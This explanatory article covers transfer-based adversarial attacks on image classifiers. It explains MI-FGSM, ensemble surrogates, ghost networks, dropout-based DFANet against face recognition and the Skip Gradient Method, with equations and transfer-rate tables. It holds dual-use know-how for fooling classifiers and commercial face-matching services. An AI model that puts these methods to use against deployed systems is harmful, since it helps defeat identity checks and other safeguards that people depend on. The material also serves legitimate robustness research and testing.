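# Virtual surrogate ensembles: making many attack models by perturbing one

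## Why attackers use several surrogate models

A virtual surrogate ensemble is a set of neural networks that an attacker makes by randomly changing one trained image classifier. The attacker uses the set to build images that fool other classifiers whose internals the attacker has not seen. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, computed change that makes a network give a wrong label while a person still sees the same picture. Researchers also build such images, mostly to test how robust a classifier is before anyone relies on it.

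How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows about the network. An attacker with white-box access has the network's architecture and weights, and so can calculate how each pixel affects the output. An attacker with black-box access doesn't have these. They may be able to send queries and read the scores or labels, or they may have no contact with the network at all.

An attacker with no access to the target model can still attack it because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network often fools another. The attacker uses full knowledge of a network they do hold, the source model, to build adversarial examples against it, then sends them to the target model. Any model on which the attacker computes gradients along the way is a surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies. In *Adversarial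 Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) put it at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the source model, the target model and the dataset.

### Climbing the loss

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wrote the attack as a constrained maximisation. Take an image x with correct label y, and a loss J that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability (usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability). The attacker wants the altered image x* that solves

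maximise J(x*, y), subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side of the inequality is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Many experiments set ε to 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and stricter ones use 8.

No formula gives the answer, so attackers climb towards it. The gradient of J with respect to the image has one number per pixel, and the sign of that number is the direction in which to move the pixel if the loss is to rise. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by the whole of ε in that direction, once. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes T small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

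x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))

With a step size of α = ε/T, the steps together cannot exceed the budget. MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced, adds momentum. It keeps a running total g of past gradients, starting from zero, and follows the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts gradients from different steps on a common scale. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and in the 2017 experiments the attacks transferred best at around μ = 1.

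Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-pixel image is x = (100, 150), the gradient at x is (0.6, −0.2), ε = 16 and T = 10, so that α = 1.6. I-FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises the first pixel by 1.6 and lowers the second by 1.6, giving (101.6, 148.4). MI-FGSM first divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, 0.8, which gives g₁ = (0.75, −0.25). The signs are unchanged, so MI-FGSM produces the same image in this step.

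The methods first differ at the next step. Suppose the gradient at the new point is (−0.1, −0.3). I-FGSM moves the first pixel back down, giving (100, 146.8), which undoes half of its previous step. MI-FGSM adds the rescaled gradient (−0.25, −0.75) to g₁ to get g₂ = (0.5, −1), so it raises the first pixel again, giving (103.2, 146.8).

### Overfitting to one model

I-FGSM almost always fools the network it attacks. In 2017 Dong and colleagues ran ten steps of it on Inception v3, a convolutional image classifier. Every image fooled Inception v3, but only 16% to 23% fooled each of three other networks. One-step FGSM fooled Inception v3 less often, at 72%, but fooled the other three more often, at 25% to 28%. The transfer rate fell gradually as they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised the transfer rate to between 36% and 49%.

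*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred methods, found the same pattern when it reran the standard attacks. Images made with I-FGSM fooled the source model, a ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time. They fooled only 7.5% of the time a ViT, or vision transformer, which uses attention between image patches instead of convolutions. MI-FGSM raised the rate on ViT to only 14.5%.

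Each network's loss has its own local maxima, and an attack that greedily increases the loss on one network will often stop at a maximum that other networks do not have. Dong and colleagues described this as overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data and does badly on new data.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) maps how five networks label the images in a flat slice of image space around one photograph. For one of them, the convolutional network VGG-16, the region of correctly labelled images has a small hole. The other four networks have no such hole, so an adversarial example that lands there fools VGG-16 but none of the others. The map covers only one slice around one photograph, so it illustrates how an adversarial example can fail to transfer but doesn't measure how often this happens.

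### Averaging over several models

The same 2016 paper is the origin of the ensemble attack. Liu and colleagues conjectured that an image which stays adversarial for several models is more likely to stay adversarial for one more. They averaged the output probabilities of k networks and attacked the average as if it were a single network. For an attack that aims at a particular wrong label y′, the objective was

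minimise −log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(y′ | x*) ) + λ · d(x, x*)

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to y′, the weights αᵢ sum to one, and d is the distance between the two images.

A 2016 study used 100 test images and five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each classifier in turn was the target for adversarial examples made by attacking the other four together. At least 94% of the untargeted examples fooled the target, compared with 61% to 95% of those made from a single model, depending on the pair. The gain was larger for targeted attacks. Other networks gave the intended label to at most 4% of targeted examples made from one model, compared with 11% to 46% of those made from four.

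There is some reason to doubt the size of those 2016 numbers. The test used only 100 images, so each image accounts for one percentage point. The perturbations were also large. The untargeted ensemble examples differed from the originals by a root-mean-square of about 17 pixel values, which is impossible under a budget that limits each pixel value to a change of 16.

Under that budget the gain is smaller but still clear. In 2017 Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM to attack three networks together, and the transfer rate to a held-out ResNet-152 was 69.6%. Attacking any one of the three alone gave between 36% and 51%. They also found that averaging the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities, worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues used four convolutional surrogates instead of ResNet-50 alone, and MI-FGSM's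 transfer rate to two transformers rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

Adding more surrogates of the same kind does not always help. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023), going from two surrogates to four gained around 20 points, but adding convolutional networks to the ensemble improved transfer only to other convolutional networks.

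The two-pixel image shows roughly what averaging does. Suppose the gradient is (0.6, −0.2) on one network and (−0.5, −0.3) and (−0.4, −0.4) on two others. The average is (−0.1, −0.3). Using the first network alone would move the first pixel up, but using the average moves it down. The second pixel moves down either way, since its gradient is negative on all three networks.

Real gradients are much less aligned than this. In 2016 Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of different networks and found it close to a right angle for most images. Yet in the slice of input space they plotted, the boundaries of the five networks lined up well. For all five, moving along VGG-16's gradient left the region of correct answers sooner than moving in a random direction. So the networks seem to be vulnerable in some of the same directions, though their steepest directions differ, which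 is roughly what an averaging attack needs.

Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial example to training a model, where the surrogates are the training data and transfer is generalisation. Attacking one source model is then like training on a single data point. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied this analogy in targeted attacks on up to 64 surrogates. The success rate grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

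In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial examples tend to transfer better when the loss around them is flat and when they are close to a local optimum of each surrogate model. The loss is flat where it changes little when the input moves slightly.

### What an ensemble costs

Each surrogate adds training time, graphics card memory, and a forward and backward pass at every step of the attack. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, timed the attack itself on 1,000 images with MI-FGSM. Four ResNets took 1.8 minutes and 7.3 GB of memory, while four networks from the heavier DPN family took 6.4 minutes and 21.9 GB. These figures are modest for one batch of images, but computation grows in proportion to the number of models used per step, and more elaborate attacks compute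 many gradients where MI-FGSM computes one. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers have typically used fewer than five models.

Yang and colleagues raised the average transfer rate over eight target models, four of them defended, from 72.6% to 93.2% by using twenty surrogates instead of four, which took about five times the time and memory. The gains shrink as more surrogates are added, and plain averaging can also fail. In the 2024 experiments of *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, the gradients increasingly cancelled each other as the number of surrogates grew, until MI-FGSM had almost no average gradient to follow. Optimisers that reduce the variance between gradients, or encourage them to align, avoided the problem.

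An attacker can avoid most of the gradient computation by sampling a few models at each step. Yang and colleagues drew four of their twenty models at random at each step, computed gradients only for those four, and reached 88.4%. This method still requires twenty trained networks.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to acquire several surrogate models. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, called it computationally prohibitive to acquire a family of diverse models. Yang and colleagues see no point in limiting the number of models when so many are free to download. They are surely right about ImageNet, but Li and colleagues' concern applies to attackers whose task has no public stock of classifiers, or who have only a single leaked or home-trained network. Nearly all the experiments on virtual ensembles use ImageNet, where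 attackers need them least.

### What there is to perturb in one network

An attacker with one network can try to make the other surrogates by perturbing its weights or activations. The weights are set by training and are the same for every image, so adding noise to them changes how a layer treats all images. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes from one particular image. Setting some of them to zero leaves the weights unchanged and affects only what one layer passes to the next during that computation.

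Many image classifiers have a further part that is easy to disturb. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built their networks, the ResNets, out of residual blocks, each of which computes

y = F(x, W) + x

Here x is the activation that enters the block, and F is what a few layers with weights W compute from it. The "+ x" is the skip connection, which carries the input past those layers and needs no weights of its own. In a follow-up paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argued that such connections let signals travel directly from any block to any other, forwards and backwards.

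An attack depends on the backward pass. The derivative of a residual block's output with respect to its input is 1 + ∂F/∂x, where the 1 (strictly an identity matrix) comes from the shortcut. Multiplying the shortcut by a random number λ changes the 1 to λ, which alters every gradient that passes through the block. Li and colleagues proposed virtual ensemble members called ghost networks, which they create by randomly scaling the shortcuts in residual networks and randomly dropping activations in other networks.

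### Accurate and different

In 2020, Li and colleagues set two requirements for the members of an ensemble: each should have a low test error, and they should be diverse. If an altered copy no longer recognises pictures, its loss is unrelated to the target model's, so increasing that loss does not help the attack. Identical members have identical gradients, so averaging ten of them gives the same attack as using one but takes ten times the computation.

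Separately trained networks meet both demands fairly easily, since training makes each one accurate and a different random start or architecture makes it different from the others. In a virtual ensemble the demands conflict, because the random change that sets a member apart from the source model also damages its accuracy. The attacker has to perturb the model enough to make the members differ, but not so much that they become inaccurate.

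By diverse, Li and colleagues meant that the models had converged at different local minima, so training had settled on different solutions. Perturbed versions of one source model have not themselves converged. They scatter around a single solution, and whether they count as diverse depends on what one measures. The theory in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also assumes that surrogates are drawn independently from the whole population of classifiers. Even the paper's own 64 downloaded models did not strictly meet this assumption, and variants of one network are much further from meeting it.

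Li and colleagues nonetheless concluded from their 2020 experiments that the number of networks is what matters, and that "it is less necessary to independently train different networks". Can random changes to one trained model replace separate training, and if only partly, how much of the ensemble's advantage do they recover?

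## Random dropout and scaled skip connections

Li and colleagues circulated the ghost network method in 2018 and published it in 2020. An attacker makes a ghost network by drawing one set of random numbers that perturb every block of the source model. Ghosts of the same source model differ only in these numbers, so the attacker never has to store the networks themselves. Li and colleagues call the perturbation "erosion", whether it drops activations, as in Inception v3, or scales skip connections, as in the ResNets.

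### Dropping activations

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero at each step, which keeps the network from depending on any few of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Li and colleagues switched it back on while computing the attack and added it to every block, instead of only where the network's designers had placed it.

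Write f_l for the function that turns the activation x_l of layer l into the next activation. Under dropout erosion the layer computes this instead:

g_l(x_l) = f_l( r_l * x_l / (1 − Λ) )

The star multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of the mask r_l is 1 with probability 1 − Λ and 0 otherwise, so the erosion magnitude Λ (Lambda) is the share of activations set to zero. Dividing by 1 − Λ keeps the average input to f_l the same. With Λ = 0.006, the value for Inception v3, about six of every 1,000 activations become zero and the rest are scaled up by 0.6%. When Λ = 0, the ghost is identical to the source model.

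The attack needs the gradient, and the chain rule gives it as a product over all the layers between l and L:

∂x_L/∂x_l = ∏ᵢ [ rᵢ/(1 − Λ) * fᵢ′( rᵢ * xᵢ / (1 − Λ) ) ],  i = l, …, L − 1

Each mask appears twice. Inside fᵢ′, it zeroes the dropped activations, which changes the point at which the layer's derivative is taken. Outside fᵢ′, it blocks the gradient at those entries.

These losses compound with depth. With Λ = 0.006, a route through 50 layers with a mask at each one survives all the masks with probability 0.994⁵⁰, or about 74%. With Λ = 0.22, the probability is about four in a million. Dropping activations throughout a deep network therefore works only at very small values of Λ.

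Some classifiers already contain a dropout layer, usually close to the output, but Li and colleagues reported that switching on only that layer did not improve transfer. They put dropout everywhere so that the ghost networks would differ at all levels of feature, including the low ones. With dropout only near the output, every layer below it works almost as it does in the source model. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels is the derivative of the top few layers multiplied by the derivative of everything below them, and a new mask directly changes only the top layers' derivative. All members of such an ensemble therefore share the peculiarities of the early layers, which the adversarial example may overfit.

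### Scaling the skip connections

In residual networks Li and colleagues left the activations alone and multiplied each skip connection by a random number:

x_{l+1} = λ_l · x_l + F(x_l, W_l),  λ_l drawn uniformly from [1 − Λ, 1 + Λ]

A single number λ scales every entry of x_l in the skip by the same factor. Here Λ is half the width of the range of λ, so its values can't be compared with those for dropout. The network was trained with ordinary skips (λ = 1 everywhere) and isn't retrained with the random ones, so the ghost loses some accuracy.

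Following the activation through several blocks gives

x_L = (∏ᵢ λᵢ) · x_l + Σᵢ (∏_{j>i} λⱼ) · F(xᵢ, Wᵢ)

and the gradient has the same shape:

∂x_L/∂x_l = ∏ᵢ λᵢ + Σᵢ (∏_{j>i} λⱼ) · ∂F(xᵢ, Wᵢ)/∂x_l

The products and sums all stop at block L − 1. The leading term corresponds to the path that follows every skip connection. Every other term is one block's output multiplied by the random scaling factors of all later skip connections. In a network of sixteen blocks, the first block's output is scaled fifteen times and the last block's is not scaled.

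Li and colleagues used Λ = 0.22 for ResNet-50, which has sixteen blocks. Each λ then lies between 0.78 and 1.22, with mean 1, variance Λ²/3 = 0.0161 and standard deviation about 0.13. If we treat all sixteen skips as plain ones, although a few also resize the activation, the product of the sixteen λs scales the route through all of them. The draws are independent, so the product has mean 1 and its square has mean (1 + 0.0161)¹⁶, or about 1.29. The product therefore has variance 0.29 and standard deviation about 0.54, compared with 0.13 for a single block. In about two draws out of three, it lies between 0.52 and 1.47.

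The ghosts differ because the terms in the sum get different factors, which changes how much each route contributes to the gradient. Scaling the whole gradient by one positive factor would not change the result of I-FGSM or MI-FGSM.

In another two-pixel example with invented numbers and a single block, the skip route contributes (0.5, −0.3) to the gradient and the residual layers contribute (−0.45, 0.1). On the source model these add up to (0.05, −0.2), so the attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second. A ghost with λ = 0.85 has the gradient (−0.025, −0.155) and would lower both pixels. A ghost with λ = 1.15 has the gradient (0.125, −0.245) and agrees with the source. Random scaling flips the direction of change for pixels where the two routes nearly cancel and the source model's gradient is therefore small. In a real network, scaling also changes the activations that reach later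 blocks, and so changes those blocks' derivatives.

### Setting the erosion magnitude

Li and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on the ImageNet validation images while raising Λ from zero, and kept the value at which accuracy had dropped by about 10%. For dropout, this value was 0.006 on Inception v3 and 0.012 on Inception v4. For scaled skips, it was 0.22 on ResNet-50, 0.16 on ResNet-101, 0.12 on ResNet-152 and 0.08 on Inception-ResNet v2, which combines the Inception and ResNet designs.

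The values of Λ for the three ResNets fall as the networks get deeper, as one would expect from compounding. The calculation above gives a standard deviation of 0.54 for ResNet-50, 0.57 for ResNet-101 (33 blocks) and 0.52 for ResNet-152 (50 blocks), so the 10% rule seems to have picked roughly the same total disturbance for all three. This is a rough check because it covers only the route along the skips, but it suggests that Λ means little without knowing the network's depth.

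The rule is practical because it needs only the source model and some labelled images, not the target model. But it is based on accuracy, so a 10% drop may not be where examples transfer best, and the figure looks like a convenient round number. Later researchers have often just copied the resulting values. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which compares many transfer attacks, set Λ = 0.22 for both an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained to resist adversarial examples, though the second network could well have a different accuracy curve.

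### One ghost per step

Ghosts cost nothing to make, but attacking them all does cost something. An attacker who averaged ten of them at each of ten steps would compute a hundred gradients, where the attack on the source model needs ten. Li and colleagues avoided this with the longitudinal ensemble, which runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image and draw one set of masks or scalings, which defines the first ghost.
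2. Compute the gradient of the loss on that ghost alone, and take one ordinary I-FGSM or MI-FGSM step.
3. Throw the random numbers away and draw new ones, which define the next ghost.
4. Compute the next gradient on the new ghost, at the image as the previous step left it, and carry on until the steps run out.

Ten steps use ten ghosts and ten gradients, so the attack takes almost exactly as much compute as it would on the source model. It combines the ghosts by adding one step from each to the image, without averaging over them.

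With I-FGSM this works like a vote. Li and colleagues used a budget of ε = 8 and ten steps of size 1, clipping each pixel to stay within the budget. If seven ghosts push a pixel up and three push it down, it ends 4 above where it started, and if they split evenly it ends where it began, provided that it never hits the limit. With MI-FGSM and a decay factor of 1, the running total after ten steps is the sum of ten rescaled gradients, one from each ghost, which is closer to a real ensemble average. It still differs because each ghost computes its gradient at a different image, and the earlier ghosts' gradients affect the images used for the later ones.

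The random draw that Yang and colleagues made at each step in 2025 relies on the same principle, but with separately trained networks.

### Experiments S1 to S5

To find out how much of this works, Li and colleagues ran five attacks from each of six source models, on 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine networks in the study classified correctly. They averaged the transfer rate over the networks that the attack had not used. Three of the nine had been through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples in order to resist them. That and the small budget keep the rates low. The 2020 results for ResNet-50 were:

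| Experiment | Surrogate at each step | Ghosts in total | Gradients per step | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | the source model | 0 | 1 | 16.3% | 29.4% |
| S2 | one ghost, the same at every step | 1 | 1 | 8.4% | 17.4% |
| S3 | one ghost, new at every step | 10 | 1 | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| S4 | ten ghosts, the same at every step | 10 | 10 | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| S5 | ten ghosts, new at every step | 100 | 10 | 35.9% | 50.6% |

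S2 differs from S1 only in replacing the source model with a ghost, so the gap between them shows how much erosion weakens the surrogate. In the 2020 experiments, I-FGSM examples made on one ghost transferred about half as well as those made on its source, and on Inception v3 the transfer rate fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. Any gain from the method must therefore come from using many ghosts.

S2 and S3 require the same computation, and both attack one ghost at a time. The only difference is that S3 changes the ghost between steps, which raised the rate from 8.4% to 23.4% in the 2020 results. I think this is the most informative comparison of the five, because the ghosts are equally damaged in both and only their number differs. The comparison of S3 with S1 matters more to someone choosing an attack. For the same computation, attacking ten ghosts in turn gave a rate about 7 points higher than attacking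 the source model.

S3 attacks ten ghosts in turn, and S4 attacks all ten together. Under I-FGSM in 2020, S3 gained 7.1 points over the source model and S4 gained 12.5. The longitudinal ensemble (S3) therefore gains 5.4 points less than S4, but it uses a tenth of the computation.

S5 takes as much compute as S4 but draws ten new ghosts at each step instead of keeping the same ten. This raised the rate by another 7 points in 2020, so using more than ten different ghosts still helped. The comparison between S5 and S3 is less clean because both the number of ghosts and the number of gradients change.

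Momentum and ghost networks help separately. In the 2020 table, MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, beat I-FGSM by at least 9 points in every row, and the five experiments ranked in the same order with both attacks. S3 gained 10 points over S1 with momentum and 7 without. If momentum and ghost networks helped in the same way, the gain should have been smaller with momentum.

The other source models followed the same pattern less evenly. These are the 2020 transfer rates under I-FGSM:

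| Source model | Erosion | Λ | Source model (S1) | Ten ghosts in turn (S3) | One hundred ghosts (S5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | skips | 0.22 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 35.9% |
| ResNet-101 | skips | 0.16 | 17.8% | 23.7% | 35.9% |
| ResNet-152 | skips | 0.12 | 16.7% | 21.1% | 60.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | skips | 0.08 | 8.3% | 11.2% | 14.6% |
| Inception v3 | dropout | 0.006 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 12.3% |
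| Inception v4 | dropout | 0.012 | 7.3% | 10.0% | 19.4% |

Dropout erosion gained little for the same amount of computation. On Inception v3, using ten ghosts in turn raised the success rate by one point to 6.3%, and attacking all ten together in S4 gave the same rate. It took a hundred ghosts to make a clear difference there. The 60.1% for ResNet-152 is far out of line with the other two ResNets. Ten ghosts together reached only 25.6% on that network, so using new ghosts at each step would have more than doubled the rate, whereas on ResNet-50 it raised the rate by a quarter. I would give the 60.1% little weight without a repeat run.

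None of the five experiments compares a ghost network with a separately trained one. Li and colleagues made that comparison in a different series of experiments, using three ResNet-50s.

### Later tests of ghost networks

Ghost networks have done less well in targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target model gives one particular wrong label. *RaPA* (2025), which proposes removing random weights from the source model, tested ghosts of a ResNet-50 against sixteen target models. The ghosts succeeded 29.7% of the time. DI and RDI, which randomly transform the image, reached 26.8% and 42.0%, and DWP, an earlier method that prunes weights, reached 48.0%.

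The ghost result is worse than it looks, because the attack already included RDI and ran for more steps. If the figures are directly comparable, adding ghosts gave a result about 12 points below RDI alone. *RaPA* reports this test in an appendix, as a comparison with a rival method, and may not have tuned Λ for the new task. But a targeted attack needs surrogates that still represent the intended class well, so a ghost that has lost 10% of its accuracy could plausibly do worse there than in an attack that accepts any wrong label.

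*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, made ten ghosts of a WideResNet-101-2 trained to resist attack, then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on the ghosts themselves. On average, they still classified 51.54% of images correctly. Ten models made with LGV, which briefly trains the same network further at a high learning rate, classified none correctly.

Random scaling of the skips therefore left much of the source model's defence in place, while LGV's further training destroyed it. *RobustBlack* uses this difference to explain why ghosts helped more than LGV when both the source and target models were defended. The surviving defence also suggests that a ghost stays close to its source model, which is useful for attacking a defended target from a defended source but less desirable if the aim is variety.

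### Dropout in face recognition

Li and colleagues ran ten steps, so their longitudinal ensemble had only ten members. More steps could have added more members, and an attack on face recognition from the same year built a much larger ensemble this way.

A face recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, altered a photograph of one person until its embedding came close to another person's. The attack uses the same loop of small signed steps as I-FGSM, with a budget of 10, but it lowers the distance between embeddings instead of raising a classification loss.

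Their method, DFANet (short for dropout face attacking network), draws a new random mask for the output of every convolutional layer at every step:

oᵢ ← Mᵢ * oᵢ

The backward pass uses the same masks as the forward pass, and the next step draws new ones. This is effectively a longitudinal ensemble, and Zhong and Deng may well have arrived at it independently, since they do not cite ghost networks. They ran 1,500 steps, so each adversarial photograph was updated against 1,500 members.

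The drop rates are much higher than Li and colleagues' values for Inception. Zhong and Deng dropped 10% of the activations in ResNet-50 and in SENet-50, a similar design, 5% in Inception-ResNet and 2.5% in MobileNet. A likely reason is that the masks in a residual network fall on the layers inside each block, while the skip connection carries the activation around them, so a path through the network can avoid some of the masks. MobileNet, the only one of the four without skip connections, needed the lowest rate.

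For the test, Zhong and Deng paired 100 source photographs with 100 photographs of other people, which gave 10,000 pairs. An attack counted as a hit if the target network accepted the pair as one person, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in a thousand ordinary pairs of different people. The source model was a ResNet-50 trained on the WebFace collection, and the target models had the same architecture and different training photographs. In 2020 the hit rates on two of them were:

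| Attack | Target trained on IMDb-Face | Target trained on MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| with DFANet | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Momentum | 26.8% | 14.5% |
| with DFANet | 80.7% | 58.9% |
| Momentum and random image transformations | 73.9% | 50.2% |
| with DFANet | 85.6% | 64.0% |

Dropout added 36 points to the plain attack on the IMDb-Face model and 54 points to the attack with momentum, but only 12 once the attack also shifted, rotated and resized the image at random. Varying the input with these transformations seems to give much of the same benefit as varying the network with dropout.

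DFANet computed more than a hundred times as many gradients as the plain attack, which took about 13 steps. That doesn't explain DFANet's higher hit rate, because in a 2020 test the plain attack's rate hardly changed as the steps rose from 13 to 1,500. But DFANet does need a long run to get its gains. When Zhong and Deng added dropout to the strongest attack in the table, it did worse than the original at first and overtook it only as the number of steps grew. Using only a few damaged members is worse than using none, which fits what S2 showed for a single ghost.

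In 2020, Zhong and Deng also varied the drop rate. As it increased, the hit rate rose and then fell on all four architectures, which they attributed to the same conflict between diverse and accurate members that ghost networks face. The best drop rate differed between architectures, though the curves for ResNet-50 and SENet-50 were similar. Zhong and Deng tuned the drop rate by hit rate, whereas Li and colleagues had used accuracy.

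In 2020, Zhong and Deng also tracked the distance between the two embeddings at every step for 100 pairs, on the source model and on three target models. In the plain attack, the distance on the source model fell steadily. With dropout, it fluctuated and ended higher, so the attack did worse on the network it was built on. On the target models, the distance ended lower with dropout than in the plain attack. This is what one would expect if dropout reduced overfitting, although the average over 100 pairs can't show which features of the source model the plain attack had overfit to.

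Dropout still helped when the attacker already had an ensemble, but only slightly. In 2020, Zhong and Deng attacked three separately trained ResNet-50s together and sent the resulting images to Face++, a commercial face recognition service. Adding dropout to the three networks raised the hit rate from 51.9% to 56.7% at the strictest threshold, and the gains across all their settings were about 2 to 5 percentage points.

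They then altered 4,069 photographs in a standard face-matching test, where random guessing is right half the time. Four commercial services had scored between 97% and 99.5% on the originals, but scored between 69% and 74% on the altered set in 2020. The altered photographs were made using a combination of techniques and private models, so the drop is good evidence that the services are vulnerable but shows very little about how much dropout contributed.

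Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, describe DFANet's effect as "ensemble-like", and argue that taking all surrogates from one set of trained weights limits their diversity. They instead train some surrogates starting from the existing weights and others from random weights, saving copies during training. This requires the training data and training time that ghost networks and dropout were meant to let the attacker avoid.

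## Skipping layers and using sub-networks

Ghost networks keep every layer of the source model and perturb each one slightly. An attacker can also make a different network from the same weights by skipping whole layers. This usually breaks a classifier built as a plain stack of layers, because every layer depends on the one before it. It does less damage to a residual network, because the skip connections carry the activation past the missing layers.

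### One network as many paths

In a residual network, each block computes zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the activation after block i and fᵢ₊₁ is the residual branch, the layers inside block i+1. Veit and colleagues proposed in 2016 that such a network is best seen as a collection of paths of different lengths. At every block, a signal can take the skip connection or go through the branch, so a network with L blocks has 2ᴸ paths from input to output.

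Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, applied this view to the gradient that an attack uses. Write Dᵢ for the derivative of branch i. For three blocks the chain rule gives

∂J/∂z₀ = ∂J/∂z₃ · (1 + D₃)(1 + D₂)(1 + D₁)

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one per path. The term 1 belongs to the path that takes every skip, and D₃D₂D₁ belongs to the path that goes through every branch. A network with sixteen blocks, such as ResNet-50, has 65,536 paths, and about 79% of them go through six to ten branches.

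This decomposition is exact for the gradient but not for the activations. A branch is not linear, so its output for a sum of two signals is not the sum of its outputs for each signal.

### Switching branches off at random

Huang, Sun and colleagues introduced stochastic depth in 2016 as a way of training very deep residual networks. It puts a random switch on every branch:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + bᵢ₊₁ · fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ),  b = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0

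Here p is the probability of keeping a branch. Each training step draws new switches and so trains a shorter network. After training, all the branches run. An attacker could turn the switches back on while computing an attack, as Li and colleagues did with dropout. Each draw would then give one member of a virtual ensemble.

This randomness is coarse. With sixteen blocks and p = 0.9, a member lacks 1.6 branches on average, but about 19% of draws (0.9¹⁶) leave the source model unchanged. Lowering p makes the members more varied and less accurate. Accuracy should fall more slowly if the source model was trained with stochastic depth, because it has already had to classify images with branches missing.

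Few published experiments directly test stochastic depth as a way of making surrogates. Most of the evidence comes from related methods, which weaken a network's branches by a fixed factor or drop smaller parts of it. A clean test would switch branches off in both the forward and the backward pass, change nothing else, and compare the result with the source model and with ghost networks.

### The Skip Gradient Method

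Wu and colleagues (2020) first experimented on the last three blocks of a ResNet-18. At each block they let the gradient flow back through only the skip connection or only the residual branch, and attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with I-FGSM at ε = 16. When the gradient skipped the last two branches, the transfer rate to VGG-19 rose from 52.5% to 62.1%.

The Skip Gradient Method, or SGM, turns this into a gentler rule for the whole network. It multiplies the gradient by a decay factor γ, between 0 and 1, every time the gradient passes back through a branch:

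∂J/∂z₀ = ∂J/∂z_L · ∏ᵢ (1 + γDᵢ)

A path through k branches then gets the weight γᵏ. At γ = 0.5, a path through eight branches has 1/256 of its original weight, while the path that uses only skips keeps its full weight. Wu and colleagues think this helps because the skips preserve low-level information, which is more similar across networks.

The method leaves the forward pass alone, so the network still gives exactly the same predictions. It also adds no computation.

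For their main case study, Wu and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on eight source models with γ = 0.5. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the same loop as I-FGSM, but its steps may be larger and it clips the image back into the budget. The target model was Inception v3, and these are the 2020 transfer rates:

| Source model | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% | 5.7 |
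| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% | 29.5 |

DenseNets, in which layers pass their outputs directly to many later layers, have far more skips than ResNets, and they gained most. Wu and colleagues concluded that more skips make adversarial examples more transferable. This holds within each family, but the number of skips can't fully explain the gains, because ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have sixteen blocks and ResNet-34 gained five points more in 2020.

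SGM also compared well with other low-compute ways of improving a one-model attack. In 2020 tests with ResNet-152 as the source model and γ lowered to 0.2, SGM fooled VGG-19 79.9% of the time, compared with 65.4% for momentum and 74.0% for DI. The gains partly add up when methods are combined. With DenseNet-201 as the source in the same year, momentum alone fooled Inception v3 59.6% of the time, and momentum with SGM did so 81.5% of the time.

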